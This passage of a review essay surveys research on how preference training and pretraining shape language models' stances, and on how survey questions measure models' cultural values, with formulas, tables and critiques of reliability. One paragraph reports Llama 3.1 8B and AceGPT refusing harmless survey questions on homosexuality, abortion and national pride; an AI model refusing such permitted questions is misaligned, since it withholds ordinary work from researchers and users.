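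PPO barely moved the same model on immigration, which the researchers put down to the penalty for departing from the starting model. With a weaker penalty, the stance moved further. But PPO did not always preserve earlier stances. When the model had first learned from Alpaca, PPO raised its opposition to immigration by 0.37. (The paper prints identical figures for Llama and Qwen in this condition, so at least one set is probably a copying error.)

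Preference training can therefore change a model's stance a great deal if the pairs contain opposing stances and the penalty allows it. Ordinary datasets seldom contain such pairs, partly because models tend to write answers that express similar values. In the synthetic pairs, by contrast, every judgment favours the same side, and no human pool would be so consistent.

### Freedom or love

Reward models also have leanings from before their training on preferences, since each starts as a copy of a language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined this by asking a question with a one-word answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and looking at how reward models scored many possible words. In earlier work, members of the team had compared two reward models that the same developer had trained on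 the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, and the one built on Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

To check whether this was due to chance, the team tested ten leading reward models with 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They sorted words with a dictionary from psychology that distinguishes *agency*, the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "skills"), from *communion*, relationships with other people ("family", "friends"). In the versions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words, but Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 and 2.3.

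Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the Gemma and Llama base models, before any fine-tuning or preference training, so raters had not caused it. To test whether raters' preferences could remove it, the team trained new reward models from Gemma and Llama with identical settings and comparisons. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stayed. It took about 100,000 comparisons or more to largely remove it.

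Some datasets of human comparisons are that large, including Community Alignment and HH-RLHF, which has about 161,000 for training. But the figure applies to one pair of small models and one contrast between values. A reward model built on Qwen favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one did, and it still differed from the Llama-based one at the largest amount of data tested. Other researchers had trained another pair of reward models, based on Gemma and Llama, on more than 630,000 comparisons, and a striking gap between the two remained. Their method was designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities, and it may also have preserved its leanings.

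Christian and colleagues did not train assistants with their new reward models, so they could not measure how much of the difference would have appeared in ordinary answers. Starling's country rankings suggest that some of it might never appear there. Even so, two developers who buy the same comparisons from the same raters can end up with reward models that favour different values, and neither would notice by checking the data.

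### Whose opinions reward models favour

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with people's opinions, using the Pew questions and PRISM. Elle converted each model's scores for the possible answers into probabilities and measured how closely these matched different groups' replies. The overall match depended mainly on the model, ranging from 0.73 to 0.93 for PRISM's participants as a whole. But the order of the groups, from closest match to weakest, tended to be similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the Pew questions. The models most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education.

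That is nearly the opposite of what Santurkar and colleagues found for OpenAI's trained assistants, and closer to what they found for base models, which best matched moderates and people with low incomes. At least two of the seven reward models, Starling's and UltraRM, were trained on AI judgments. A ranking shared by models with such different raters is unlikely to come from the raters. It could come from the base models' training text.

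It could also come from the way both studies measure similarity. A reward model that gives all the options similar scores produces nearly equal probabilities, which most resemble the answers of whichever group is most divided. In the study by Santurkar and colleagues, ada, one of the smallest models, matched every ideological and income group better than all the larger models did. Ada seems more likely to have spread its probability widely than to have captured Americans' opinions best. Neither study's scores can distinguish shared opinions from the lack of a clear opinion.

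Elle argues that the shared ranking of groups matters more than the overall match, because preference training depends on relative rewards. But those are the relative rewards of two answers, and a ranking of groups doesn't show which answers a reward model would promote. Elle's test of prompting is more directly useful. Instructions to answer as a member of a particular group hardly changed how well the reward models matched that group, so developers probably can't correct a reward model's leanings just by telling it whom to represent.

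### What a different rater pool could change

Swapping one group's ratings for another's made little difference to the models that Ali and colleagues trained. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried a much sharper change, using Pew questions on which the majorities of two groups disagreed, such as 200 questions that divided Democrats and Republicans. They made eleven training sets in which the share of one group's answers rose from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps, and trained three base models on them with different sequences of methods.

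The models exaggerated the majority view in their training examples. If most of the examples gave the Democratic answer, for instance, the trained model usually gave it even more often than the examples did. The exaggeration also appeared when the researchers used each model's full probabilities instead of only its most likely answer. The effect was weakest when training ended with GRPO, and letting the models reason before answering largely removed it. On questions not covered in training, the models shifted in the same direction, but by less.

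So whose views enter the data can have a large effect, at least when every example states an opinion. But Liu and colleagues used majority answers from polls rather than raters' choices between whole replies, and all their groups were American.

A second experiment began with Llama models that already leaned towards one party. Another round of supervised fine-tuning, on roughly equal shares of the two parties' answers, brought every model back to an even balance. DPO with equal shares left the models close to where they had started, and the researchers needed a clear majority of answers from the other party to bring a strongly partisan model back to the middle.

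The objectives explain the difference. Supervised fine-tuning makes a model imitate the proportions in its examples, whatever it did before. Preference training adjusts the starting model. If a share $p$ of raters prefers answer B to answer A, the Bradley-Terry formula and the exact solution of the training objective together give

$$\frac{\pi^*(B)}{\pi^*(A)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

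If the raters are evenly divided, the last factor is 1, so a model that began by giving A 90% of the time will still do so. For the two answers to become equally common, B would have to win 90% of the comparisons at $\beta = 1$, but only about 55% at $\beta = 0.1$. A company could therefore recruit a representative pool and still get a model that keeps its original preference, or one that exaggerates the preference of a modest majority.

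Models can also pick up leanings from data that seem unrelated to values. Liu and colleagues had pairs of models with opposite leanings answer 5,000 school mathematics problems, then trained smaller models on each model's answers. The smaller models' opinions differed in the same direction as those of the original models. The same happened when the questions tested common sense or general knowledge instead. Developers who fine-tune on another model's output may therefore import its leanings even if the data include no opinion questions, and their own raters may then have to counteract those leanings.

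New raters are most likely to change a model when the prompts cover subjects they care about and the answers they compare take different positions. Suppose a developer replaced its American raters with Filipino ones, and a prompt asked whether to leave the family shop for a job abroad. If both answers told the user to take the job, the new raters could make the advice warmer but could not teach the model to recommend talking to the user's father first.

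## How survey questions are used to measure a model's values

Most studies of language models' cultural values use survey probing, in which researchers ask a model questions from international opinion surveys and compare its answers with those of the human respondents. Researchers use these surveys because they supply thousands of questions with recorded answers from dozens of countries.

### From questionnaire to answers

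Many survey questions make no sense for a model, so researchers first choose which ones to ask. Libovický (2026) used 143 questions from the World Values Survey in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*. Libovický left out questions about income, health and personal experience, and reworded others, for example by changing "your life" to "human life".

Researchers may leave the country out of the prompt to try to bring out the model's default answers. In cultural prompting, they tell the model to answer as someone from a particular country, such as Thailand, would.

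Some researchers then read off the probability that the model gives to each option. Others turn off the randomness in the model's output and take one answer, or leave it on, ask many times and count the answers. This choice can change the result substantially. Libovický compared a small Mistral model with Americans by putting every answer on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaging the squared differences between the model's mean answers and the Americans'. When the model reasoned before answering, the result was 0.022 with repeated sampling and 0.188 with the randomness off. The same calculation gives 0.009 for the US and Britain and 0.069 for Germany and Iran. So with repeated sampling, the model looks about as close to Americans as some other Western countries are, but with the randomness off, it looks further from them than Iran is from Germany.

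### Measuring the distance

The last step is to compute how far the model's answers are from those of each country's respondents. One common measure is the Jensen-Shannon distance. If $P$ is the model's distribution over the answer options, $Q$ is the country's, and $M$ is the average of the two, the distance is

$$d(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M)}$$

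$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the same divergence as in the RLHF penalty, computed over the answer options. With logarithms to base 2, $d$ is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no option has a nonzero probability in both. Researchers often average $1 - d$ over all the questions and report the result as a similarity score.

Suppose a survey asks how justifiable divorce is, from 1 to 10. Half of a country answers 1 and the other half answers 10. A model answers 5 half the time and 6 half the time. Three common measures give three different verdicts:

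| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between means | The average answers, both 5.5 | 0, a perfect match |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | The share of answers each option gets | 1, no overlap at all |
| Wasserstein distance | How far answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other | 4 points out of a possible 9, or 0.44 |

A model that gives two different answers to a question can have the same mean as a country where nobody gave either answer. The Jensen-Shannon distance reflects this difference, but it ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country answered 10, a model that always answered 9 would be as distant by that measure as one that always answered 1. The Wasserstein distance takes the order into account.

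Models give many middling answers. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 40% of a Qwen model's answers to direct questions were 5 or 6 out of 10. A researcher looking only at averages could mistake this tendency for moderate opinions.

Some researchers instead compare the model with one respondent at a time and average the agreement. On a question with ordered options, a model scores highest by always giving the group's median answer, and lower if it reproduces the group's real spread of opinion. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, fine-tuned six small models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. Average agreement rose for every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. But the models' answers on behalf of people from different countries became much more alike, with the average difference falling below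 11 points, compared with 37.9 among the human respondents.

These measures also treat each question separately, while people's opinions on different questions tend to be correlated. Someone who wants religion to play a larger role in society, for example, may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický compared these patterns of correlation in models and human populations. The pattern for the Mistral setup with the low score of 0.022 differed from the Americans' by 1.62, although no two of the human populations differed by more than 0.95.

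### GlobalOpinionQA

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compared an assistant's answers with those of survey respondents in different countries. Anthropic, their employer, had trained the assistant with RLHF and constitutional AI. They collected 2,556 multiple-choice questions in a public dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, with 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's international surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. They recorded the probability that the model gave to each option and used the Jensen-Shannon similarity score to compare it with the share of each country's respondents who had chosen that option.

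When the prompt named no country, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the US, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, but the most similar answers aren't necessarily close. One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. Assuming everyone else chose democracy, the model's similarity score on this question is about 0.55 for Americans and 0.22 for Russians.

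The team also varied the amount of RLHF training and was surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model's answers resembled. This agrees with the later evidence that ordinary preference data often leave a model's stances largely unchanged.

In a second experiment, the researchers asked the model how someone from a named country would respond. Its answers moved closer to those of people in that country, but sometimes reflected stereotypes. About 31% of Russians, and a similar share of Americans, say sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when asked how a Russian would respond, and its explanation cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity.

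The third experiment translated the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish without naming a country. The model's answers were not most similar to those of people who speak these languages. For example, when asked in Russian, the model gave answers more similar to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians.

### Models on the cultural map

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, used only ten questions, the same ten that Inglehart and Welzel had used to draw their cultural map of the world. The questions cover happiness, trust, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, political goals and qualities to encourage in children. Principal component analysis, a statistical procedure, combines the answers into the map's two axes, one running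 from survival to self-expression values and the other from traditional to secular-rational values. Together, the axes account for 39% of the variation in people's answers. A country's place on the map is the average position of its respondents.

The final version of the study, published in 2024, placed five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on a map of 107 countries and territories. The researchers told each model that it was "an average human being" answering a survey, turned off randomness in its answers and, for all but GPT-3, averaged the results over ten wordings of the instruction. They measured the straight-line distance on the map from each model to each country. All five models were on the self-expression side, nearest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

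Next, the researchers told the models that they had been born and were living in a particular country. For GPT-4o, this reduced the average distance to the named country from 2.42 to 1.57 and brought the model closer to 71% of the countries. The distance to Jordan fell to 0.36, but the distance to Finland rose to 2.43, making the model's answers much less like those of real Finns.

GPT-3.5's answers were much more secular than GPT-3's. Tao and colleagues suggest that the raters' biases may have contributed, but they offer this as a conjecture because OpenAI also made other changes between the two models. The map compares only averages, so it doesn't show whether a model gives middling answers or answers as divided as those of a country's population.

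Newer models still lean Western, but a model's exact position is much less certain. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) tested twelve models. Ten answered enough questions to have a position, and all ten were on the self-expression side. But changing only the prompt's tone moved one model by 2.4 units, about equal to GPT-4o's average distance from a country in the original study.

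### Different ways to name a country

Newer studies of cultural prompting also have mixed results. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) used the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of national culture, such as individualism. Naming the country in the prompt brought seven of eight models closer to the six countries in the study. DeepSeek-V3.1's total distance from them fell by 24%, while Llama 3.1's rose by 38%. Averaged over the models, the prompts improved the match for Japan, India, China and the US, but worsened it for France by 14% and Iran by 4%.

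Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested whether the way a prompt indicates a country affects a model's answers. They put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models, for 13 countries and in seven languages. The table shows how much each prompt reduced the Wasserstein distance (on a scale from 0 to 1) between the model's answers and those of the country's respondents, compared with the unmodified English questions. A negative number means that the answers moved further away. The prompts in the first column name no country, so their answers are compared with those of everyone who took the survey in that language.

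| Model | Translation only | "I am from ..." | "Answer as if you are from ..." | "How do you think someone from ... would answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a forecast worked best for three of the models. The gains were largest on religion and small or negative on many questions about trust in institutions and democracy. Even with the forecasting prompt, GPT-5.4 narrowed the gap by only about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. The model gave one answer per question, and a single answer cannot match a divided population. In the divorce example, any answer from 1 to 10 would leave a gap of 0.5. Part of the 0.270 therefore reflects disagreement among the respondents rather than the model's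 errors.

A good forecast of survey answers is also evidence of what the model has learned about a country, but not of the values in its ordinary answers. A model could predict Jordanians' responses well and still give a Jordanian user advice that few Jordanians would give.

### Does skill in a language bring its speakers' values?

Few users tell a chatbot which country they come from, but many write in their own language. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) tested whether models that are better at a language also express values closer to those of its speakers, such as whether a model that writes better Danish expresses values closer to those of Danes. The study covered Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, and used three of Google's Gemma models and three of OpenAI's models.

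The researchers told the model to imagine a survey of random people on a topic and write their replies. The prompt did not name a country or ask for the model's own opinion. GPT-3.5 then sorted the replies into those for and against, which gave a share in favour for each topic. The researchers measured how well these shares correlated with those in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart.

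Among the Gemma models, those with better language skills matched the values of each language's speakers better in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, this was true only in English. There was no significant relationship in Danish or Portuguese, and in Dutch the more skilled models matched worse. With only three models in each family, these trends could easily depend on one unusual model. In Dutch, five of the six models were closer to American values than to Dutch ones. In Danish, three were closer to American values, and in Portuguese, none were.

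The best predictor of a good match was self-consistency, or how similar a model's stances were when the researchers raised the same topics again. This may be partly a statistical effect, because shares that vary at random between attempts cannot correlate strongly with anything. The highest correlation between a model and a population was only about 0.4, while most pairs of countries in the study correlated at 0.7 to 0.95. A survey of almost any other country in the study would probably predict Danish opinion better than these models' answers in Danish.

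### Is a country a culture?

All these studies compare models with countries, although people within a country disagree. Durmus and colleagues acknowledged that averaging a country's answers was a simplification, and that it was unclear how to handle dissent.

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared models with individuals instead. They used the European Social Survey of 2023 and 2024, with 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. They put 47 of its questions in English to ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, 20 times each, and took each model's most common answer. On each question, the alignment score between a person and a model is

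$$1 - \frac{|h - m|}{R}$$

Here $h$ is the person's answer, $m$ is the model's and $R$ is the number of options. A person's overall score is the average over the questions that all ten models answered.

The population's average score ranged from 0.581 to 0.745, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large had the two highest averages, and both tended to choose the middle of the scale. A middle answer is never more than half the scale away from anyone's, so part of their lead may come from cautious answers rather than shared values.

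The researchers then tested how well a person's country alone predicted their score. Country explained 7.3% of the variation between individuals for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15% and 22% for the other models. Fifteen personal characteristics, including age, education, income and religion, together explained about as much as country did. Country and these characteristics combined explained the most variation for Claude Opus 4.7, at 42.8%.

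These percentages measure agreement with a model, not values themselves, so two people with very different values can have the same score. But they do show that a national average is a poor guide to how closely a model's answers match a particular person's. Sweden had the highest average score across the models and Bulgaria the lowest, and the 0.09 gap between them was wider than the gap between any two groups the study compared within a single characteristic. Still, Muslims scored 0.035 below the overall average, and people who struggled on their income scored 0.039 below those who lived comfortably. A developer could bring a model closer to Bulgaria's average answers without bringing it any closer to the answers of many Bulgarians.

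These characteristics account for little of the difference between countries, which hardly shrank when the team reweighted the samples to give every country a similar mix of people. How much country explains also depends on the questions. For most of the models, it explained much less on the survey's 21 items from Schwartz's theory of basic values than on the full set. The full set also included topics such as European unification and trust in the United Nations, on which answers may depend more on a country's current politics and media.

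Social scientists also disagree about how much countries shape people's values. Wightman and colleagues recount that Fischer and Schwartz argued in 2011 that values vary much more within countries than between them, while Akaliyski and colleagues argued in 2021 that nations shape values more strongly than differences within them do. The European results give each side some support, and country might matter more in a global sample.

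Models may also exaggerate how far people in a country agree. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, had ten models answer World Values Survey questions on behalf of ten countries, with six prompts each, and measured how much the answers agreed with one another. The models' answers agreed more than human respondents' did in 10 of 12 subject areas for the five more ethnically diverse countries, and in 8 of 12 for the five more homogeneous ones. On religion, the models usually gave the same consensus answers as the people, but with less dissent.

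### What the method takes for granted

Survey probing assumes that a model has a consistent outlook to measure. If its answers change with the wording, the language or the run, its position on a cultural map applies only to the prompts used. Rystrøm and colleagues found low self-consistency, which is one reason to doubt the assumption, and other researchers have tested it directly.

The method also assumes that survey questions measure a model's values. Tao and colleagues point out that people's answers to such surveys correlate with their behavior, but that one cannot assume the same of a model. A model might choose the middle option on every question about family duty and still advise a user to accept a job abroad before talking to his father.

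The questions also have to cover what matters to the people concerned. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) rejects survey statistics altogether as a test of cultural alignment. Only two of the ten questions behind the cultural map, on political goals and children's qualities, make respondents choose some things over others. The other eight each ask about a single subject. None of the ten asks about food, so a model could match France's position on the map exactly without reflecting that the French consider their cuisine an important part of their culture.

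## Whether survey answers show a stable understanding of culture

Psychologists expect a questionnaire to be reliable, giving similar results when repeated, and valid, measuring what its designers intended. A broken thermometer that always shows 20 degrees is reliable but not valid. Surveys of language models should be both, but researchers seldom check even their reliability. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviewed fourteen instruments for measuring models' values or cultural orientation and found that only three came with reliability statistics.

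### Testing three assumptions

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind survey probing. *Stability* means a model's cultural leaning stays the same when a question is presented differently but keeps its meaning. *Extrapolability* means matching a culture on a few issues predicts matching it on others. *Steerability* means a prompt can make a model answer as members of a given culture would. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, usually with random sampling turned off.

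The stability test used 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, with the options listed either from "very important" down to "not at all important" or in reverse. It also varied whether the model had to reply with a number or the full text of an option. All five models changed their answers significantly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect was often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the comparison. Reversing the list could therefore change a model's apparent position by more than countries typically differ.

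One cause of unstable survey answers is that models favour particular option labels. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which LLaMA-30B chose A for 34.6% of 1,000 balanced questions and D for only 15.8%. Researchers can largely cancel this measurement bias by asking each question with the options in every position and averaging the results.

Khan and colleagues also tested preferences that the models did not state directly. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, producing 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The five models then judged the letters. The researchers varied whether the models judged the letters side by side or separately, whether they gave written reasons, whether the scale had four, five or six points, and whether they judged as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. They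 tested each of these four changes on all six dimensions, and 14 of the 24 tests showed a significant difference. Asking for reasons had its largest effect on the preference between long-term and short-term orientation and almost no effect on power distance, the acceptance of hierarchy.

Some of these changes affect more than presentation. A model that writes out its reasons has more text to base its rating on, and a career coach might reasonably look for different things in a letter than a hiring manager. Khan and colleagues took the changes from research on people, whose ratings also shift, but they didn't have people rate the letters, so the experiment can't show whether the models were less stable than recruiters would have been.

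To test extrapolability, the team divided 65 countries among the five models. Each model answered Hofstede's 24-question survey as someone from each of its 13 countries would. An algorithm then grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions, and again by their scores on every smaller set of dimensions. With only a few dimensions, the groups matched the full grouping barely better than chance, but the same was true of the countries' real scores. This is a good reason to distrust short questionnaires for both people and models, but it doesn't show that models understand culture less well than people do.

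The steerability test used the same 180 questions. When told to answer as a person from a given country, the models gave answers that were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from one another. An automatically optimised prompt, which included examples of real answers, reduced the ratio to 1.94. Khan and colleagues conclude that people from another country are a better guide to a country's opinions than a model told to represent it.

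The ratio probably exaggerates the failure. The country figures appear to be averages, which lie close together, while a model has to pick one of the options. Suppose two countries average 2.4 and 2.6 on a four-point question. They are 0.2 apart, but a model that answers 2 or 3 is on average 0.5 away from them. That is 2.5 times as far, and no other option is closer. The fall from 6.14 to 1.94 also shows that the prompt caused much of the original distance.

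### Reasoning and repeated answers

Libovický found the gap between sampled answers and a single answer in other models as well as Mistral, and asking a model to reason before answering also changed the results. The table compares four small models with Americans using the same squared-difference measure, so a lower number means a closer match.

| Model | Number only, randomness off | Number only, sampled | With reasoning, randomness off | With reasoning, sampled |
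|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

Qwen looks most American in the first column, Llama in the third, and Mistral in the other two. Sampling brought every model closer, partly because an average of many answers can fall between two options, as a country's average does. Libovický recommends combining reasoning with at least 100 samples, while most earlier studies used ten or fewer. That combination gave the best match for three of the models, but it doubled the distance for EuroLLM compared with sampled numbers alone.

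The models' answers to different questions were also often more tightly linked than people's. Treating each run of the questionnaire as one respondent, the overall strength of the correlations was about 1.66 among people, 2.80 for Mistral with reasoning and 3.33 for Qwen without reasoning. The models' answers on national pride and cultural identity were especially uniform. These models tended to produce opinions in sets, whereas a person who is proud of their country may still distrust its army.

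The design may have strengthened this tendency, because the model answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation and could stay consistent with its earlier replies. The correlations in Llama's answers with reasoning were close to the human level in strength, at 1.70, but they linked different questions. All four models have nine billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones may behave differently.

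### Comparing three ways to extract an answer

Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, compared the three most common ways to determine a model's answer to a survey question: reading the probability of the option's letter, reading the probability of the whole answer, and extracting the model's choice from a freely written response. They asked open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters 206 World Values Survey questions. They also changed the prompt style, reversed the option labels, and replaced letters with numbers.

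These changes altered the results of all three methods. Using the probability of the whole answer gave the most stable results, and larger models were more stable than smaller ones with every method. For some models, counting the letter A with or without a preceding space could change more than half of the answers.

Shen, Singh and colleagues point out that a method that always gave every option the same probability would be perfectly stable but uninformative, so they also checked whether the answers responded to relevant information. Naming a country in the prompt generally moved the answers closer to that country's, but for some models, including Llama 3.1 70B, it hardly changed how closely the free-text answers matched. A researcher who looked only at probabilities might overestimate how much naming a country affects what a user reads.

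### Positions and rankings

Nguyen and Ahmad compared the noise in each model's answers with the differences between models. For every model and question on the cultural map, they calculated

$$\text{noise-to-signal ratio} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the variation when the same prompt is repeated, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the variation across 30 wordings of the instructions, and $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ is the spread of the models' average answers. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 combinations (42%). It was above 1 on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o, but on only two for the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

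Despite its name, $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ measures differences between models, not between human cultures. If all the models gave nearly the same answer, the ratio could be high even though each model's own answers varied very little. A high ratio means the question cannot distinguish one model from another, but a model's answers might still be clearly closer to Finland's than to Jordan's.

Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic speakers, refused to answer the one on national pride. Nguyen and Ahmad observe that safety training tends to block the questions on which cultures differ most. When they reworded the question about God to avoid a refusal, it became the least reliable of the ten. Restoring the original wording moved it to sixth place.

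Didenko and colleagues report more stable results. Their benchmark, GYROval, describes situations with two defensible courses of action and counts how often a model picks, for instance, the more traditional one. They tested 20 models, 11 of them also in Russian and at a second level of randomness. Scores moved by more than 20% of the scale when the model's assigned role, the topic or the language changed, but the models' ranking stayed largely the same.

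This suggests that models have lasting differences in outlook, which single questions measure badly and many scenarios together measure better. But it doesn't justify the usual practice of comparing models with countries. A ranking of 20 models can be correct even if every score is too high by a fifth of the scale, but an error of that size would put a model next to the wrong country.

### Coherent preferences in larger models

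The strongest evidence that models have consistent values comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, mainly at the Center for AI Safety, wrote 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, from "You receive a pet parrot" to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders to cancel out a simple preference for one letter.

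They then tested whether each model's choices fitted a single ranking. Their statistical model gives every outcome an average utility $m$ and a variance $v$. The predicted chance that a language model picks outcome A over outcome B is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_A - m_B}{\sqrt{v_A + v_B}}\right)$$

The formula uses the cumulative normal distribution, $\Phi$, where the Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic function. It predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, while the largest models produced them in less than 1%.

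The rankings also predicted some free-text answers. When the team asked questions such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with their highest measured utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models in a meaningful sense. They also found that larger models' rankings were more alike, which they attribute to overlapping training text. Many models could share one consistent outlook, so coherence doesn't imply cultural variety.

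"Utility Engineering" estimated how much language models value saving different numbers of people in different countries, then calculated which numbers they value equally. In its best-known result, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. The researchers acknowledge that the same model might deny any such preference if asked directly.

Khan and colleagues tested what happens when GPT-4o can decline to choose. They asked it to compare 11 countries in pairs, once on a four-point scale that forced it to lean towards one country and once on a five-point scale that included "No preference". The four-point scale again produced unequal values. On the five-point scale, GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair.

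That result undermines the claim that GPT-4o would readily trade American lives for Japanese ones, but the unequal answers still need an explanation. Indifference should produce no consistent ranking of countries, so the forced choices seem to reflect some association, even if a weak one. That association could matter when an application offers no neutral option, such as when a company asks a model to rank aid projects. The experiment also tested only one finding in one model, and it does not address the low rate of preference cycles across 500 outcomes. Forcing raters to choose in RLHF can likewise make near-indifference look like a preference.

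### Do stated values predict choices?

A stable survey answer would still be of little use if the model's advice didn't reflect it. Shen, Singh and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo write everyday scenarios to match survey questions. In one scenario, for the question about the importance of family, a character's spouse suggests taking in their elderly parents, and the character either agrees and prepares a room or proposes a nearby assisted living facility. The tested models rated both actions, and the researchers compared these ratings with the models' survey answers. Most correlations were weak, between 0.1 and 0.3, though two Qwen models reached about 0.4.

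The scenarios may account for some of the weakness. A person devoted to their family could still choose the facility because it offers better care, and that choice would count as evidence against their devotion even though devotion motivated it.

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) tested whether language models' stated values match the actions they choose, across 12 countries and 11 topics such as religion, work and health. They asked six models to answer as if from one of the countries and say how far they agreed with each of 56 values from Schwartz's research. In a separate task, the models chose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. A language model wrote all 14,784 actions. Twenty-seven people with relevant cultural backgrounds checked a sample of 90 and judged 88% of them correct.

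Of the six models, GPT-4o-mini had the closest match between statements and actions, with an average score of 0.564, while GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 0.179. GPT-4o-mini's score ranged from 0.673 for the US to 0.471 for the Philippines. Three of the models tended to score lower for African and Asian countries than for North American and European ones.

These figures are F1 scores, which combine two kinds of error, rather than percentages of matching answers. The researchers coded disagreement with a value as the positive case, so the score apparently depends on the few values that a model rejected. Suppose a model rejects six of the 56 values in its statements and six in its actions, and three are the same. Its statements and actions match on 50 values, or 89%, but its F1 score is only 0.5. The researchers also collected 7,106 mismatches from all six models. If that is the full number, the actions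 contradicted the statements in about 16% of some 44,000 cases.

A few of those mismatches are also doubtful. In one Indian workplace scenario, a model rejected "social power", defined as control over others and dominance, but chose the action of delegating tasks and keeping the team to its deadlines. Many managers who dislike domination would do the same. The lower scores outside the West may reflect a real weakness, but the generated actions could also have represented values less well in those settings.

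People's choices often differ from their stated values too, so it helps to compare models with people. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into multiple-choice questions whose options expressed different Schwartz values. Ten models, five American and five Chinese, and 47 people born and living in the US answered these questions and a standard values questionnaire. The correlation between questionnaire answers and choices was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Each correlation covers only ten Schwartz values, so the difference is too small to show that models are less consistent than people.

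Every pair of models made choices in the scenarios that correlated at 0.99 or more, whatever the models' countries of origin. Individual people differed widely, but their average choices also correlated at 0.99 with the models'. GPT-4o and Qwen had written the options, and those based on some values may have been better advice than the rest. If so, almost any sensible adviser would choose them, and the agreement would be weak evidence about values.

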